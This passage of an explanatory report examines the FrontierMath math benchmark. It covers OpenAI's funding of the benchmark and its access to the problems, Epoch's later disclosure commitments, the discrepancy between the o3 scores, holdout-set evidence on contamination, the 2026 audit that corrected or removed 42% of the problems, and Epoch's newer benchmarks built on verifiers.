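Another commenter on *Some lessons* doubted that the advantage was large, because OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose, or hire mathematicians to write new ones, and lose only a little time. Epoch also had a reason to let a laboratory run the test itself, since getting the best performance out of a model can be very expensive. The commenter put OpenAI's bill for a different benchmark, ARC, at about $400,000, as much as two or three Epoch researchers earn in a year. These points are reasonable, but OpenAI evidently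 thought the problems worth paying for, and the post's author doubted that it could make an equally good test from its existing training data.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Meemi welcomed this and withdrew an earlier second-hand report that OpenAI had used the problems for validation. Meemi still expected the company to use the problems in developing later models, which McAleese's assurance did not cover.

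In response to concerns about AI risk, Epoch says it never set out to slow AI down. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and it describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on work that speeds up or slows down AI as long as the main purpose is to improve public understanding. This policy is coherent, and FrontierMath fits it. But it doesn't resolve the objection of contributors who had assumed otherwise, because Epoch had not told them the fact that might have corrected their assumption.

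Some people who cared about AI risk still thought the benchmark was worthwhile. One LessWrong commenter agreed that Epoch had made a mistake but guessed that the benefit of informing the world outweighed any acceleration of AI. Another put the chance of that below 15%. Neither had a way to measure the benefit or the harm, so their disagreement depended on how much each valued public information about AI.

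### Whether Epoch could still be a neutral evaluator

Readers in November 2024 would have taken FrontierMath for an independent test, and Epoch had promoted it as a way to eliminate concerns about contamination. They did not know that OpenAI, one of the companies Epoch was testing, had paid for the test and could see the answers. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful", and called on the company to explain how it had used the material. Meyer also asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but had received no reply by publication.

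Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate and that it had no incentive to lie about its internal results. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought this naive. Romer argued that a scientist who lies about results may lose a career, but a technology company can profit from a lie that lasts long enough to secure a dominant position, since its customers will then have no alternative. Romer also dismissed the holdout set as an illusion, because OpenAI had the statements in advance and could pay mathematicians to solve them, while no other company would have the same chance.

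Romer showed that OpenAI could cheat, but did not show that it had. Withholding only the solutions is a weak safeguard against a company determined to cheat. Epoch later withheld the problem statements for 20 Tier 4 problems, which is better but still imperfect, because Epoch normally has to send a problem to a company's servers to test that company's model. Romer's prediction that OpenAI would not let Glazer assess o3 independently was too pessimistic, since Epoch tested the released model later in 2025.

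Rute (2025), writing in an online forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean, thought people were being "way too hard" on Epoch, even though it had made "a huge mistake". Earlier benchmarks were usually public, so any company could train on them, and many contained errors. Compared with these, a mostly private benchmark that one company could see was still an improvement. The comparison is fair as far as contamination goes, but FrontierMath's users did not know that OpenAI had seen it, whereas users of a public benchmark know that every developer has.

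Even *Some lessons* called FrontierMath extremely valuable and supported Epoch's work. Several critics could tolerate OpenAI's funding and access but objected to the secrecy.

### What Epoch promised, and what it did next

In January 2025 Epoch promised to publicly disclose industry funding and data access, and to make this information available to contributors before they took part. Sevilla went further in June, promising that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them and name its funders at release. Epoch could provide that access by publishing a benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee. These commitments were not legally binding, although some LessWrong users had wanted binding ones.

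Epoch has released three more sets of problems under the FrontierMath name:

| | Source of money | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 (2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI has 28 of 48 private problems; no other AI company has any |
| Open Problems (2026) | Schmidt Sciences for the pilot, then also sales of access | Problems are public; anyone can buy the programs that check answers |
| Erdős (2026) | Not stated | Problems and code are public |

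Tier 4 meets the January promise better than the June one. OpenAI had already commissioned the harder problems by January 2025, and meemi understood that the company would own them too. On the website for a Tier 4 symposium, Epoch AI told mathematicians that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath and had access to all but some held-out problems, though some contributors wrote Tier 4 problems outside the symposium. Access remained unequal, and Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results. The June promise applied only to future benchmarks, so Tier 4 did not break it.

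FrontierMath: Open Problems was the first real test of the new policy. It consists of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, each with a verifier program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI named the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences at the top of its announcement of the 14-problem pilot, and committed to selling access to the verifiers on uniform, non-exclusive terms. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the collection had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026.

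Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the benchmark as independently developed and solely owned by Epoch. It also says that OpenAI was the only organisation to have bought access to the verifiers by July 2026. This let OpenAI check its models' attempts automatically and as often as it liked, while others had to email each solution to Epoch. OpenAI's rivals could have bought the same access, which they could not do with the original FrontierMath. Buyers must also tell Epoch and the problem's contributor when a verifier accepts a solution, so the terms do not allow OpenAI to keep a success to itself. Epoch kept its promises here, but OpenAI was still helping to pay for a FrontierMath benchmark.

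Access is simplest for the newest set, 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because anyone can read them and run Epoch's code. However, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names no funder, although Epoch's attempts at the problems with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used more than $220,000 of computation. Epoch may have had no sponsor to name because it paid for everything from its general funds, but it could have said so.

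Epoch has been more explicit about evaluations that companies commission. Its *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* opens by identifying xAI, Grok's developer, as the client. Epoch also keeps a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the Tier 4 results page.

Epoch AI's published client list has three entries for OpenAI: the development of FrontierMath in 2024–25, and a FrontierMath data audit and the Open Problems verifiers in 2026. OpenAI thus appears to have paid for both FrontierMath's problems and the audit that exposed its errors. Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, paid Epoch in 2026 to test a mathematical AI system on FrontierMath, and Anthropic funded a small pilot for a different benchmark in 2024. The list doesn't include prices, so it doesn't show how much Epoch depends on any of these companies. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds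 in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry apart from its client work.

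## Whether FrontierMath's scores could be trusted

A FrontierMath score can be misleading if the developer trained its model on the problems or used them to choose between versions of the model, or if Epoch's stored answers are wrong. OpenAI denied training o1 and o3 on the problems or using them in development, but outsiders had no direct way to check this. The evidence on wrong answers is much stronger, because Epoch eventually reviewed the whole benchmark and counted them.

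### What a holdout set can detect

A holdout set can reveal memorised solutions, because they would help a model only on the other problems. It is much less useful for detecting whether OpenAI used the benchmark during development. Suppose OpenAI tried 20 changes to a model and kept the ones that raised its FrontierMath score. The score would be a fair measure if those changes made the model better at mathematics in general, but it would overstate the model's wider ability if they only made it better at FrontierMath's style of question, with one answer that a computer can check. In both cases the model would improve on both groups of problems, so no gap would appear. Errors in the answer key would not show up either, since they would presumably be about as common in both groups.

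### The o3 discrepancy

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and found that it solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dated Epoch's results to 18 April and saw the gap as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely.

The two tests used different versions of o3. OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed", according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). The December version probably also used more computation. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying in December that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it did far more work on each answer. The article called the 25% figure a likely upper bound. OpenAI also ran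 the model in its own scaffold.

The problems had also changed. OpenAI used an early version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch used the 290 private problems of the finished base set, which Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) lists as the version of 28 February 2025. The change cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set still contained those problems, a model that solved all 45 and none of the new ones would have scored 45 ÷ 290, or about 16%. Even if 10 of the 45 had become public and no longer counted, it would have scored about 12%.

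A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%. Glazer, who had the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, found that it was extremely long and that the model caught many of its own mistakes. That supports the view that extra computation explains much of the gap, though Epoch did not know exactly how OpenAI had run its tests.

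None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Memorised answers help a model whoever runs the test, so if o3 had learned them, the released version should have done well for Epoch too, though testing that version cannot rule out that the December one had seen some answers. OpenAI's December announcement also included a lower score for o3, of 10% or less, which is close to what Epoch found. The headline figure was misleading mainly because it described a system that customers could not use.

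Epoch does not appear to have published a separate score for o3 on the 50 held-out problems, although it withheld their solutions to test OpenAI's models. The 290-problem set is easily mistaken for the holdout set because its version name ends in "private". Its problems are hidden from the public, but OpenAI had the solutions to most of them. A holdout score might not have shown whether that access helped o3. At a success rate of 10%, o3 would have solved about 5 of the 50 problems, so only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

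### The held-out problems in Tier 4

Tier 4 provides better evidence, because OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of the tier's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, one by hand in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch's usual scaffold. The model solved 6 of the 48 private problems in each run, and 8 different problems across the two. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single manual run.

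| | Solved, of the 28 OpenAI has | Solved, of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, one run | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |

GPT-5 Pro did worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it couldn't, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. Google had no access to the problems, and its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came within one problem of GPT-5 Pro's score.

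However, eight solved problems are a very small sample. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, chance alone would put five or more of the eight among the held-out problems about 18% of the time. Had two of those five been among the problems OpenAI could see, the solve rate would instead have been slightly higher with access (18%) than without (15%).

GPT-5.2 Pro's results are more lopsided, in favour of the held-out problems. Epoch AI correctly took them as "no evidence of over-fitting". But chance alone would favour the held-out problems this strongly only about 2% of the time, so those problems may well be easier for AI models, or may have contained fewer errors. Either would weaken the test, because the difference in difficulty could hide a modest benefit from access. Scores for other companies' models on the same two groups would help to settle this.

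### The 2026 audit

During the GPT-5.2 Pro run, Epoch found that two Tier 4 problems were faulty and that it had marked correct answers to them as wrong. Correcting these raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about four percentage points. Many other problems turned out to be faulty too.

Epoch's launch review of FrontierMath gave more cause for concern than its estimate of about 1 error in 20 problems suggested. The estimate came from a second review of only 35 problems, in which Glazer and colleagues found two wrong answers. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 19%. The reviewers also found six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. If no problem had both a wrong answer and a missing assumption, 8 of the 35 (23%) were faulty.

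On 11 May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's main page. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were right. It promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. A month later, on 12 June, Epoch AI released version 2:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
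| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 | 19 | 147 |
| Share of original | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical". A missing condition or a slip in the code can change the final number, causing the scoring script to reject a correct answer. Epoch reported that models ranked in a similar order on version 2 but all scored higher. So version 1 was a decent guide to which model was ahead, but it understated how much of the mathematics the models could do.

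The errors probably distorted other findings too. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled more than 120 runs of various models and estimated that the models would probably solve less than 70% of the problems, however many attempts they had. Some of the remaining problems may have been out of reach only because their stored answers were wrong. Epoch had also held a contest in which eight teams of people solved an average of 19% of 23 base-set problems in four and a half hours. If those problems were typical, about 10 of the 23 had errors.

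Epoch AI lists the audit among its 2026 engagements with OpenAI, but there is no sign that this biased the corrections in OpenAI's favour, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of version 2 at its release. By October, Epoch was also checking other AI benchmarks. In that month's *Epoch Brief*, Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, a programme of audits meant to give readers a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

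### Scores on version 2

In September 2026 OpenAI published these scores for Tier 4. The last column converts each score into a number of problems, assuming that the scores refer to the 41 private problems.

| Model | Score | Approximate number solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

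Tier 4 is therefore saturated. The base set had slightly more room for improvement in mid-2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% and Claude Fable 5 scored 87%. Each model missed between 30 and 40 problems.

Memorised answers probably don't explain GPT-6 Astra's score. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out ones remain. If OpenAI still had no access to those, the model solved at least 12 of them without having seen the answers. This is also good evidence that the stored answers to those it solved are now right, since the model and the problems' authors reached them independently.

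### Benchmarks without an answer key

Epoch's newer benchmarks use problems that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them, so no developer could have had the solutions in advance, and Epoch has no stored answers that could be wrong. Epoch still needs a reliable way to tell whether a proposed solution is correct.

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have never found one, though a computer can quickly check a candidate. Other problems require a construction that works for every positive integer, so the model must write an algorithm, which the checking program tests on large integers for which nobody knows an answer. For some problems, Epoch AI accepts strong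 numerical evidence in place of a proof.

These verifiers can reject a correct solution or accept one that exploits a loophole. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers would not reliably detect correct solutions. Some problems may also have no solution of the required kind, or only one too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable, so failing any single one is weak evidence about a model's ability.

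A success is much more informative than a failure. Two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the first AI solution by prompting GPT-5.4 Pro to attempt a problem rated "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could then all solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own scaffold. Epoch removes solved problems because later models could look up the answers. As a result, the benchmark does not produce a score for comparing models over time, though it does show how hard a problem AI can solve.

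FrontierMath Erdős states 68 conjectures in Lean, a proof-checking software. A model can solve a conjecture by either proving or disproving it. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the statement that Epoch supplied, with no extra assumptions. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In Epoch AI's first results, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models solved none.

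Comparator cannot check whether Epoch's Lean statement matches Erdős's original question. If the statement left out a condition, a model might find a trivial counterexample and get credit without answering that question. Epoch took 50 of the statements from a library maintained by Google DeepMind and used AI to write the other 18, which were reviewed by Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems. Epoch still warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that the statements might contain errors, and it was seeking further expert review. The statements are public, though, unlike most of the original FrontierMath.

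The wording of a problem can change its answer. An earlier project's AI system disproved Erdős's problem 741 under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a third reading remains open.

Low scores can also be misleading, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to derive a known result that Lean's library lacked. Contamination will also return once solutions to the 68 problems appear in training data. Epoch proposes comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.
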